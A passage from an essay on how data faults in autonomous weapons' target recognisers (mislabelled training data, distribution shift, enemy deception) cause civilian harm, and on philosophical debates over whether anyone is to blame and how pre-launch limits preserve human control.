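An enemy can also create these problems on purpose. Camouflage mostly causes missed targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets on his front because they are camouflaged. Missed targets can endanger civilians indirectly, because they give an army a reason to lower the threshold for identifying a target, which increases false positives.

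Deception can also make a harmless object look like something else. Popular Science reports that when researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, an object recogniser identified the apple as an iPod. In war, false signals or misleading appearances could hide a military object from a weapon or draw the weapon towards a civilian one.

Deliberate deception makes average error rates much less useful. Suppose a recogniser fails in 1 per cent of test conditions. If the test was representative, weather would produce those conditions about 1 per cent of the time, but an enemy who discovered them could try to produce them every time.

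False data can affect an attack before the weapon is launched. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher who has studied data problems in military systems, described to Popular Science a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports an area as almost free of civilians. Soldiers acting on the report might not know it was faulty or have time to check it. If a commander used the report to decide where an autonomous weapon may attack, the limits meant to protect civilians would be based on false data.

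### The Air Force test and newer measurements

The best-known military example of distribution shift comes from a 2021 talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force. The American news site Defense One reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target recogniser performed well when its sensor had a slanting view and only one surface-to-surface missile to find. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the recogniser was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data.

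Simpson gave no figure for the software's accuracy in the original conditions, so the story does not show that accuracy fell from 90 to 25 per cent, though it is easily read that way. The 90 per cent was the software's confidence in its answers, about three-quarters of which were wrong. Simpson found this overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy. Air Force Times later wrote that the software had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but the original article describes a test.

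The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we cannot tell from the account which change caused the failure. Simpson also did not say how many images the test used or what counted as accurate. His talk is good evidence that a recogniser can fail badly with high confidence, but it gives little support for any particular figure.

Shaya's experiments are a better guide to the effect of angle because they used the same types of vehicle and the same amount of training data throughout. Steep views were the hardest. When the training data contained no images from 60 degrees, accuracy at that angle never exceeded 41.6 per cent, whichever other angles were included.

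There is less published evidence that networks remain highly confident under distribution shift than that they become less accurate. Shaya describes the network's wrong answers as confident, but the experiments recorded which vehicle it named, not its confidence score. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) addresses the question more directly. It examines methods for estimating a radar detector's performance from its own outputs, without labels, and finds that one common family of methods tends to overestimate performance when the environment changes. An army that trusted such an estimate could wrongly believe that its detector was still working.

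Figures for software in military use are scarce. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that the Maven Smart System, an American decision-support system, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven fell below 30 per cent. The figures are second-hand and at least two years old, and they do not separate missed targets from false positives. Newer versions may well be better. The drop in poor conditions is consistent with Shaya's results and Simpson's account, but nobody outside the armed forces can say how large it would be for a weapon now in service.

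### Known unknowns

The main policy study of these faults is *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Holland Michel argues that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used in its development and testing, and that such data are hard to collect in war. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list the most common problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between development and deployment.

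Holland Michel concludes that autonomous systems will have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", which he calls known unknowns. He means that some failure will happen, but no one can predict which one.

If a recogniser wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles and 100 of them pass, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. With 500 vehicles it is above 99.99 per cent. An army that uses the weapon for long enough can therefore be practically certain that the weapon will misidentify a civilian vehicle, but cannot predict from this which one it will be.

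A gambler similarly knows how often a die will show a six but not when. Under distribution shift, a commander knows less than this, because the 2 per cent error rate was measured in the test and the rate on the battlefield may be quite different. The errors may not be independent either. If the recogniser mistakes one farm truck with a canvas cover for an army truck, it will probably make the same mistake with the next. The commander then knows that errors will occur, but not how many or whether they will come in clusters.

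Some failures are too predictable to be called "impossible to anticipate". Nobody could have predicted which missiles the Air Force's recogniser would get wrong, but because it was trained on oblique views, it was obviously likely to make mistakes on views from directly overhead. Simpson introduced the result with "What a surprise", apparently in irony. Engineers can list fog, new angles, new vehicles and returning civilians as likely sources of error, even if they can't predict each error.

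Testing can turn some of the remaining failures into known risks. In an example from Popular Science, a camera confuses trees with civilians during testing, so soldiers know to look out for the mistake. The article compares this with an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people. If radiators never appeared in a test, soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting. Spazian and colleagues caution that testing may not cover every problem a complex system could meet in a complex environment.

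Holland Michel also claims, in a UNIDIR press release (2021), that autonomous systems are unique among complex weapons because their ways of failing are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This seems overstated, since ordinary missiles also fail in ways their designers did not foresee. A more useful contrast is that a missile with broken guidance usually misses, while an autonomous weapon with a data fault may fly correctly and hit the wrong object.

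Spazian and colleagues describe what they call a paradox about responsibility. It may not be possible to hold people responsible for harm from a technical problem they could not specifically anticipate. But everyone knows that all autonomous systems fail, and that knowledge may itself be a reason to expect harm.

### Which faults remove which kind of control

A data fault can defeat any of the three practical conditions of human control: prediction, information and timely intervention. The table shows the condition each fault weakens most, though many faults weaken more than one.

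| Fault | Condition it weakens most | How it does so |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that follow a pattern | Information | The test counts mistakes as correct answers, so the commander gets a false error rate |
| Vehicles, views or groups of people missing from the data | Prediction | The test results do not cover them |
| Misleading patterns | Prediction | The weapon reacts to things such as the ground, which the commander has no reason to consider |
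| Changed inputs | Prediction | The error rate from the test no longer applies |
| Changed share of real targets | Information | The commander does not know how many alarms will be false |
| Changed meaning of the same appearance | Information | The labels were once right, and nothing in the picture shows that they are now wrong |
| Missing or damaged sensor data | Intervention | An automatic stop that uses the same sensor receives the same bad data |
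| Deliberate deception | Prediction and intervention | The enemy chooses when the weapon fails and may keep its score high |

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer another way to judge control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) summarises their account as requiring that a system track the relevant human reasons and that its outcomes be traceable to a human who understood its capabilities. The munition fails to track reasons when it attacks because of a canvas cover, since the commander's reason for attacking trucks was that they were military. If an engineer knew that the recogniser relied on canvas covers and let the army use it anyway, the outcome is still traceable to her, even though the weapon did not do what anyone wanted.

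A fault weakens human control most when nobody involved can notice it before the attack. By that standard, a change in the share of targets is among the less serious faults, because a commander with a recent traffic count can work out the consequences. Bad weather is often visible before launch. Engineers who record what their collection contains can find many of its gaps, and Shaya's background-only test can expose one kind of misleading pattern with one extra training run.

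Wrong labels that follow a pattern are probably the worst data fault that can arise before a weapon reaches the battlefield. The engineers, the testers and the commander can all do their jobs properly and still believe a false error rate. As a result, no one understands what the weapon can do, and any resulting harm is hard to trace to anyone except perhaps the people who made or approved the labels. Every munition that carries the software also has the fault, so a mistake on one road can recur wherever the army uses the weapon.

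Once the weapon is in use, a changed meaning is the hardest fault to detect from the weapon's own data, because the sensor works, the picture is familiar and the score is high. Correcting it requires current knowledge of who is driving the pickups, which the weapon cannot get after launch. Deliberate deception can be just as hard to detect and is easier to repeat, but an army at war has reason to expect it.

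## The view that unforeseeable failures leave no one fairly to blame

Some philosophers hold that if a weapon kills the wrong person because of a failure nobody could have foreseen, blaming anyone would be unfair. The best-known arguments for this view concern machines rather unlike the water-truck munition, so they need some adjustment to apply to data faults.

### Machines that their makers cannot predict

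*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) introduced the term in its title for autonomous machines. In Matthias's example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what a candle normally does, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Users can control a device because its instructions, written or merely understood, describe how it will behave. Matthias thinks this fails for machines that learn, because nobody can write accurate instructions for them.

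He holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can choose freely on the basis of those facts. In one of his examples, a vehicle on Mars films the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and uses these records to judge new ground. Then it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that caused the accident. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars.

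Unlike the Mars vehicle, the munition does not learn while in use, because its parameters are frozen. But Matthias also points out that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so its makers have to infer this from tests. He adds in a footnote that an error rate does not solve the problem, since even knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance does not guarantee against errors or help to settle who is responsible. By this reasoning, a commander who knew that the recogniser misidentified 2 per cent of civilian trucks still lacked the knowledge he needed about this particular truck.

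This goes too far, because a soldier who fires at random into a busy street knows only the odds of hitting someone, and we would still blame him. Matthias's own medical example suggests a more moderate view. The designers of a program for diagnosing lung cancer made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, though this meant more false alarms. Matthias excuses the programmer for the false alarms, provided that the program's limits are known beforehand, because a missed cancer would be worse. An army that lowered its threshold to catch more military trucks would be choosing the error that is more dangerous for civilians, so it could not claim the same excuse.

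### Sparrow's argument against killer robots

Matthias believes that society cannot do without learning machines and must adapt its morals and laws to them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks armies can and should do without autonomous weapons. The argument of Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A just war requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
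2. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon cannot justly bear responsibility for what it does.
3. Neither can the officer who sends it into battle.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them, and that the relatives of those killed are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen in any war. A weapon fails his test only if it is typically impossible to find someone responsible for the deaths it causes.

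The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case responsibility passes to those who use it anyway. If the machine learns and makes its own choices, blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The officer's orders influence such a machine but do not determine its actions. Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be responsible either, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that no foreseeable machine will have. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves.

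The argument does not directly cover data faults. In Sparrow's main example, a robot aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who it knows have surrendered, perhaps to avoid the burden of guarding them. He stipulates that there was no targeting error. He concedes that if a weapon's autonomy means only that it is sometimes unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer remains responsible for shells that go astray. The munition that hit the water truck misclassified an image and, unlike Sparrow's aircraft, had no reasons of its own for the strike.

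In a more relevant passage, Sparrow describes fighter pilots who rely on a computer to tell friends from enemies, and asks whether we can still hold a pilot responsible if the computer was wrong. This doubt arises because the pilot acted on false information, regardless of whether the computer is an agent.

### A narrower argument from ignorance

A similar argument for data faults needs only the knowledge condition. People deserve blame for a death only if they knew the facts that made the attack wrong, or would have known them if they had taken reasonable care. Some data faults cause deaths even though nobody who built, tested or launched the weapon knew of the fault or would have found it by taking reasonable care. The weapon cannot deserve blame either, so nobody deserves blame for those deaths.

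Oimann's (2023) survey of the debate, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, separates easy cases from hard ones. If a programmer deliberately makes a weapon target civilians, the case is easy because the weapon is the tool of a crime. In a hard case, the weapon causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. The narrower argument applies only to hard cases.

Blame therefore depends largely on what counts as reasonable care. If ignorance were always an excuse, an army could avoid blame by learning as little as possible about its weapons. A related danger is that commanders may use military AI as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement, which Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the technology's most pressing ethical risk.

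### The water truck under three faults

Suppose the labellers assumed that canvas covers meant army trucks, and labelled both the training and the test pictures accordingly. The commander read the test report and could not check it, so he has a good excuse for trusting it. The engineers have a good excuse only if they tried to check the labels against something other than the pictures, such as records of who owned the trucks. A second team of labellers might have made the same assumption and so wrongly appeared to confirm the labels. If ownership records existed and nobody consulted them, somebody was careless and there is no responsibility gap. If there were no records, the engineers could have done little more, except refuse to supply a weapon whose labels they could not verify.

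Suppose the labels were right but the recogniser had learned to associate dirt roads with military trucks. The commander had no reason to think the road surface mattered. The engineers have a much weaker excuse, because misleading backgrounds are a well-known problem and a basic check for them takes little effort. They would have a better excuse if they had made such checks and the recogniser had instead picked up a pattern no one had thought to look for, such as the shine of fresh paint.

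Finally, suppose the data were sound but the traffic changed because the village well failed at noon and water trucks began to use the road. The commander could not have known about the well, but he knew that traffic can change within two hours, and he chose the two-hour window. It is therefore hard for him to claim that he could not have expected any civilians. His excuse would be stronger if he had good reason to think the road was closed to them, or if the enemy had secretly diverted them onto it.

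A failure leaves no one to blame only if everyone involved has a good excuse. Unforeseeability is most convincing as an excuse for a labelling error that people honestly tried to find but missed. It often excuses only the commander when the data contained a misleading pattern, and may excuse only the engineers when traffic has changed.

### From missing blame to a ban

Campaigners took up Sparrow's argument early. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject it but call it the most important argument against killer robots. They note that Human Rights Watch credited it in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch argued in part that if no one can fairly be punished for an unlawful killing, the threat of punishment will not deter future ones and the victims will never see anyone held responsible.

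The ICRC objects to unpredictable autonomous weapons mainly because of what they may do in an attack. In its 2021 position, it asked states to prohibit those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, notably because such weapons are indiscriminate. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will hit cannot reliably direct it at military targets. If an officer volunteered to take all the blame, that might meet some of Human Rights Watch's concern about accountability, but it would not make the weapon more accurate.

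The cases in which it is hardest to blame anyone are also hard to prevent with the ICRC's rule against unpredictable weapons. A recogniser trained and tested on the same wrong labels looks predictable. Its users would sincerely report that they understood it, so the rule might not stop them from using it.

The narrower argument does not establish Sparrow's conclusion either. His standard is that a weapon is unjust if there is typically nobody to hold responsible, so a critic would have to show that hard cases are typical of the weapon rather than rare accidents. Nobody has published figures on how many wrongful attacks come from faults that reasonable care would have missed.

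### Tolerable failures

Simpson and Müller begin their reply with the children whom Joseph Kony abducted and armed in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group. They hold that Kony and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by these children, because it is negligent to give a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it. This is a good answer to Sparrow's claim about partly autonomous agents, but it has less force in a hard case, where the commander had good evidence that the weapon was competent and the evidence was wrong.

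Simpson and Müller draw their main comparison from engineering. If a driver takes a 7-ton truck over a bridge with a 5-ton limit and the bridge collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the builders are responsible. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that it comes only once in 300 years, perhaps no one is responsible, because the money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the degree of reliability that a system must have its tolerance level. They also give the example of a malaria drug that is allowed to make 1 patient in 1,000 hallucinate. Its manufacturer may owe those patients compensation without deserving blame.

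Similarly, Simpson and Müller argue that it could be permissible to use a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and that no one would be to blame for the non-combatants' deaths. So they agree with the narrower argument that some deaths can look wrongful even though no one is to blame. They deny that this makes the weapon unjust, because they think the moral question is whether it distributes risk fairly. They require that enemy civilians face a lower risk from a force with autonomous weapons than from an all-human force, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible.

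Data faults make both requirements hard to check. A tolerance level is useful only if someone can check whether the system meets it. Regulators can count patients who hallucinate, but if the labels in a weapon's test data are wrong, the estimate of r₂ is wrong too. Careful counts of civilian deaths during use might correct the estimate, but only after people had died, and the corrected estimate might not apply to the next battlefield.

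A low average risk can also be unfairly distributed. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves 11 but raises the risk for a million of those people to 1 in 100,000. Simpson and Müller accept that the second policy is objectionable because it makes some people less safe for the benefit of others. They think autonomous weapons can avoid this objection by making all enemy civilians safer than they would be with human attackers.

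A recogniser with a data fault might not do so. Suppose 10,000 civilians live near a road and human attackers would be expected to kill 10 of them, a risk of 1 in 1,000 if it falls on everyone equally. An autonomous weapon is expected to kill only 4, but all 4 will be among the 100 people who drive canvas-covered trucks. Expected deaths fall by 60 per cent, but the drivers' risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 25. The drivers could object to this weapon just as the unlucky million could object to Lenman's second policy. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, the weapon would be fair only if it reduced the risk to each group, including groups that the engineers do not know to be in danger.

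### Control over risk and the comparison with artillery

Other philosophers reply that the commander has enough control to be responsible. He could not control whether the munition hit this particular truck, but he controlled whether any truck was at risk, because there would have been no attack without his order. A soldier who fires into a busy street is responsible for a similar reason, even though he does not choose his victim.

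This is a good reply to the claim that the commander lacked control, but it only partly answers the claim that he lacked knowledge. Its defenders add that everyone knows such weapons make mistakes, a point that Holland Michel's "known unknowns" support. But a commander who was told that the recogniser misidentified 2 per cent of civilian trucks, when it actually misidentified 60 per cent, did not knowingly accept the higher risk. We can require him to explain why he launched the weapon, and perhaps to apologise to the driver's family. If he explains that he relied on a careful test that turned out to be wrong, he has answered for the decision, but his explanation does not show that he deserves blame.

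Another objection is that ordinary weapons also fail in unforeseen ways, yet we do not usually say that these failures leave a responsibility gap. In *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, Wood (2024) argues that at least one human will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon and for everything that follows from it. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus agrees that some common objections to autonomous weapons apply to established weapons too, but he still finds autonomous weapons problematic at present because they are too unpredictable.

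Artillery is a fair comparison when the recogniser's error rate is reliable, but less so when a data fault has made that rate wrong. Gunners learn from test firings how widely their shells scatter, and stray shells mostly land near the aiming point, where an officer can check for houses beforehand. A recogniser's mistakes can fall on anything in the search area that looks like a target to the software. A closer comparison is a batch of defective fuses that passed a proper inspection, then made shells fall short and kill people. There might be no one to blame for those deaths either, so the narrower gap is not unique to autonomous weapons. It may be more common with them, because an undetected fault is repeated in every copy of the software.

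The disagreement is partly about what people are supposed to be responsible for. Oimann notes that this could be a weapon's design, production, deployment or use, and that confusion over which is meant helps explain why philosophers disagree about whether gaps exist. Oimann and Tollon also trace the dispute to older, often unstated disagreements about the nature of responsibility. Wood can be right that the commander is responsible for launching the munition even if no one deserves blame for failing to discover the wrong labels. The commander's excuse for trusting the test report does not extend to his choice of the road or the two hours, which he could have made more cautiously without knowing anything about the labels.

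## The view that limits set before launch keep the commander responsible

The commander in the water-truck case never saw the truck, but he restricted the munition to military trucks on one stretch of road for two hours. He also sent only one munition, and because a loitering munition can dive only once, it could make only one attack. Some philosophers and defence analysts hold that a commander controls an autonomous weapon through limits like these and remains responsible for what it does within them.

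### Control without watching the attack

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons, proposed a strict standard of human control. A commander would need to be fully aware of the target area, able to react to any change since the attack was planned, and able to call off the attack quickly. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) object that hardly any projectile weapon has ever met this standard. Even a thrown rock cannot be called back, and people have attacked places they could not fully see since at least the invention of the catapult.

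Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, looked at how armed forces already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers to find it, and a computer then steers the missile. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming rockets and missiles without a person approving each shot. The crew sets the rules, switches the system on and watches it in case they need to switch it off. Horowitz and Scharre think people also control "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall, provided they understand how the missile will behave and what it cannot do.

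Horowitz and Scharre derive three conditions from such cases. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The weapon must be designed and tested, and people trained, well enough for them to control its use effectively. Like Roff and Moyes, Horowitz and Scharre rule out mindless button-pressing, but they do not require any one person to know everything. A pilot may rely on other people to choose the target, and those people then answer for that choice.

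It is unclear how the requirement of sufficient information applies to a data fault. A commander whose test report gives a false error rate thinks he has enough information and may have no way to find out that he doesn't. If he needs only good grounds for his belief, he meets the requirement and is accountable for the launch, but if the information has to be true, he lacked control even though he did nothing wrong. Horowitz and Scharre do not settle this, but they worry that a single failure could make an autonomous weapon attack many wrong targets.

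### Wood's distinction between extending and offloading the will

Nathan Wood (2026) defends a similar view for weapons that nobody can steer or stop after launch. In *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood argues that campaigners who demand human control over every attack are really asking for a ban. Their standard would also rule out anti-missile systems that few people object to.

Wood also rejects Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirement that a system track the relevant human reasons. He imagines a thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and cools the office when the owner wears a thick sweater. A colleague visits whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous, but the thermostat cannot respond to this moral reason for keeping the room warm. Wood holds that the owner still controls the thermostat, even if he can change the setting only early in the morning, and that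 he used his control badly by forgetting about the visitor. Similarly, someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, though not where the bullets land, and is grossly negligent.

Wood therefore focuses on whether people control the rules the weapon follows. They can do this partly through hardware, since a drone with one grenade cannot bring down a tall building and a drone with a five-mile range cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The commander also chooses the area and hours in which the weapon operates, and may be able to choose which sensors it uses, how high a score it needs before attacking, and which markings an object can carry that rule out an attack.

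Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites and might use it in farmland only at night, when enemy tanks could still be out but farmers would probably be at home. If he expected both tanks and bulldozers, he could use a version that also has a camera and require all the sensors to agree.

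Extra sensors help less if they share a fault. Suppose a camera and a radar each wrongly flag 2 per cent of civilian trucks. If their errors are independent, both will flag the same truck in only 0.04 per cent of cases. But if engineers trained both on labels from people who made the same mistake, they will probably misidentify the same trucks, and the combined rate could stay close to 2 per cent.

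Wood distinguishes systems that extend the user's will from systems to which the user offloads it. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and launches a weapon that can do so, the weapon extends his will. He may know that it could mistake a bulldozer for a tank, and attack at night to reduce the risk. Wood holds that the soldier was still in control even if the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway. Wood compares him to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that there is a small chance of civilians inside.

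A decision-support system, by contrast, can lead people to hand over the decision. The software recommends a target before the analyst has formed her own view, and she may come to trust it more than her own judgment. Wood thinks that an analyst who defers to the software no longer makes meaningful moral choices, even if she approves every strike. On this view, people can have more control over a weapon that nobody supervises than over software that needs a person to approve each attack. Wood accepts that good design and training can keep people from handing over the decision, and he calls his account of the distinction a first look.

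The distinction seems to depend more on the user than on the type of system. Wood points out that anyone who launches an autonomous weapon has to think about targets, bystanders and limits beforehand. But a commander could copy yesterday's limits and accept the manufacturer's threshold without much thought, and so defer to others much as the analyst does. Wood partly deals with this by requiring users to know a weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. He also assumes that armies act in good faith and excludes weapons that learn in the field. Even then, he claims only that people can control such weapons, not that every use of them is permissible.

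### Devitt's advance control directives

Commanders rarely have time in battle to think carefully about limits. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that they think them through beforehand and record their decisions in an "advance control directive". She models it on the medical directives in which patients refuse certain treatments, such as tube feeding, in case they later become unable to decide. The patient's earlier decision guides the doctors, and the commander's earlier decision would similarly govern a weapon that is out of contact.

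A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would simulate the weapon's missions, slowing down those too fast for a person to follow and speeding up those in which attention would wander. The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it may operate in, and the missions it may carry out. It would also set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the weapon must keep for investigators.

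In the water-truck case, a directive might have recorded the assumption that only military vehicles used the road. Investigators could then have asked who last checked it and when. But if the labels were wrong, the directive would have repeated the false error rate from the test report.

Devitt acknowledges that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because clinical conditions change quickly and people cannot plan for every situation. She thinks weapons may be easier to plan for, since armies can limit their functions and a weapon cannot change its mind about what its commander authorised. She also warns against taking confidence scores at face value. A robot's recogniser might give 95 per cent confidence that an object is an enemy truck when fog is making it misread every vehicle as a truck, or when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool it.

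The medical comparison also gives the commander a possible excuse. Misleading or insufficient information can undermine a patient's directive, and Devitt applies the same principle to commanders. She argues that a commander cannot be morally responsible for what he authorises if someone gave him only part of the facts to serve an agenda. A false test report written in good faith would leave him equally uninformed, even though no one manipulated him.

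Devitt later took a firmer position under the name Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. She calls these weapons "extensions of human will" and expects commanders to know enough about them to vouch for their behaviour. She treats errors caused by patchy data as human failures to develop, test, update or limit a weapon properly. This is plausible for most data faults but harder to accept for a labelling error that people missed despite a careful search.

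### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy also relies heavily on limits set before launch. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons that let their users apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

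Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain further input from an operator. The directive also mentions other operational constraints but does not specifically require a limit on the number of attacks. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against threats such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

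The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The strike on the water truck would count, since the commander meant to attack military trucks. The Department of Defense requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but not to eliminate them.

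Some of the rules concern data directly. The relevant staff must be able to understand and audit a weapon's data sources. Before fielding, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in the environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use that could contribute to failures. Such monitoring could reveal that civilians had returned to a road but might not reveal errors in the original labels.

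The directive requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care, and it repeats the department's principle that personnel remain responsible for their use of AI. It does not specify who would be responsible for an unintended engagement that no one could have foreseen, or whether that person would deserve blame or only have to explain the decision. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the directive an inadequate response to concerns including accountability, and found that it did not radically change the 2012 original.

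The directive may already have been updated. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, and the update was still pending in July. The Pentagon had revised its separate targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the new doctrine as suggesting that faster wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

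Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The drones could search the area for individual tanks, although they might not be able to tell which ones belonged to the formation. If the drones then violate the law of war, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the attack would bear command responsibility. Wood could reply that the commander still chose the area and the type of target. That reply is good if the commander meant to authorise attacks on any tank there, but weaker if the commander had decided to attack only that formation.

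### How limits bound the harm

Limits can restrict the harm even when nobody knows the error rate. Suppose a navy sends autonomous weapons to attack warships in a stretch of sea that also contains 2 civilian ships. If the recogniser mistakes every civilian ship for a warship, the weapons can wrongly attack only those 2. In a town with 500 civilian vehicles, the same fault could cause 500 wrongful attacks if the army sent enough munitions, but no more than 3 if it allowed only 3 attacks.

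Let C be the number of civilian objects within reach, f the chance that the weapon wrongly flags each one as a target, and K the maximum number of attacks. If the weapon assesses each object once, the expected number of wrongful attacks cannot exceed the smaller of fC and K. Whatever is wrong with the data, the actual number cannot exceed the smaller of C and K, because the weapon can at worst flag every civilian object.

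The table below shows how many wrongful attacks to expect if the false-positive rate is 2 per cent, as stated in the commander's test report, and how many to expect if the real rate is much higher.

| Situation | Rate of 2% | Rate of 60% | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea with 2 civilian ships | 0.04 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Town with 500 civilian vehicles, no cap | 10 | 300 | 500 |
| Same town, no more than 3 attacks | At most 3 | At most 3 | At most 3 |

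A limit on the number of attacks does not directly limit the number of deaths. One of the 2 ships could be a ferry with 400 passengers, while 3 cars might hold only 3 people. A careful commander would therefore have to estimate how many people each attack could kill, including anyone nearby.

A cap also does not make the weapon more accurate, although it keeps the number of victims small. Suppose the town also has 20 military vehicles, of which the weapon would flag 19. If it also wrongly flags 300 civilian vehicles, 94 per cent of the vehicles it flags are civilian. If it encounters the flagged vehicles in random order, there is an 83 per cent chance that all 3 permitted attacks will hit civilians.

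A cap on each launch can also fail to limit the total harm across an army, because every copy of the software has the same fault. If 100 commanders each permit 3 attacks, the army could make 300 wrongful attacks. The army would also need an overall cap, or a rule that everyone stops using the weapon after the first suspected mistake.

### When the limits rest on faulty data

The limit of 2 wrongful attacks at sea holds only if the navy counted the civilian ships correctly. If it missed 10 fishing boats, the weapons could hit 12 civilian vessels. The same problem arises with Holland Michel's example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports an area as almost free of civilians.

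The count can have the same fault as the weapon. Suppose an army uses a drone to count civilian trucks on a road, and the drone's software learned from the same wrong labels as the munition's. The drone will count canvas-covered civilian trucks as army trucks, and the road will appear to have only military traffic. The commander may then choose that road as the safest place to use the munition, when it is one of the most dangerous. Reports from people near the road would be a better check because they do not depend on the same labels.

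Some limits do not depend on this information. Ten munitions that can each strike once cannot make more than ten attacks, however many civilians are present. A restriction to military trucks gives much less protection against a data fault, because the faulty recogniser classifies the trucks. Limits on time and area are useful if the weapon's clock and navigation work, but the commander still needs to know who is likely to be in the area.

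### Whether accepting a bounded risk is enough for blame

Even if the naval commander has counted the ships correctly, he knows only the worst possible result. If his test report gave a false error rate, he did not knowingly accept the real risk to the ships. Criminal law has a related distinction, since recklessness usually requires awareness of the risk.

Wood would reply that people never fully control outcomes, only the actions and processes they set in motion. A soldier can fire at an enemy and hit a civilian because circumstances change while the bullet is in the air. If uncertainty about the result removed control, people would control almost nothing they do.

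This is a convincing defence of control, but Wood's examples mostly involve risks that the user understands. The soldier with the grenade knows how it explodes, and the commander with the anti-tank weapon knows about the bulldozers. Wood's own standard of competence requires a commander to be able to foresee what his weapon will do, and a commander with a false test report may not be able to. He could sincerely believe that the weapon extends his will when it actually attacks canvas covers.

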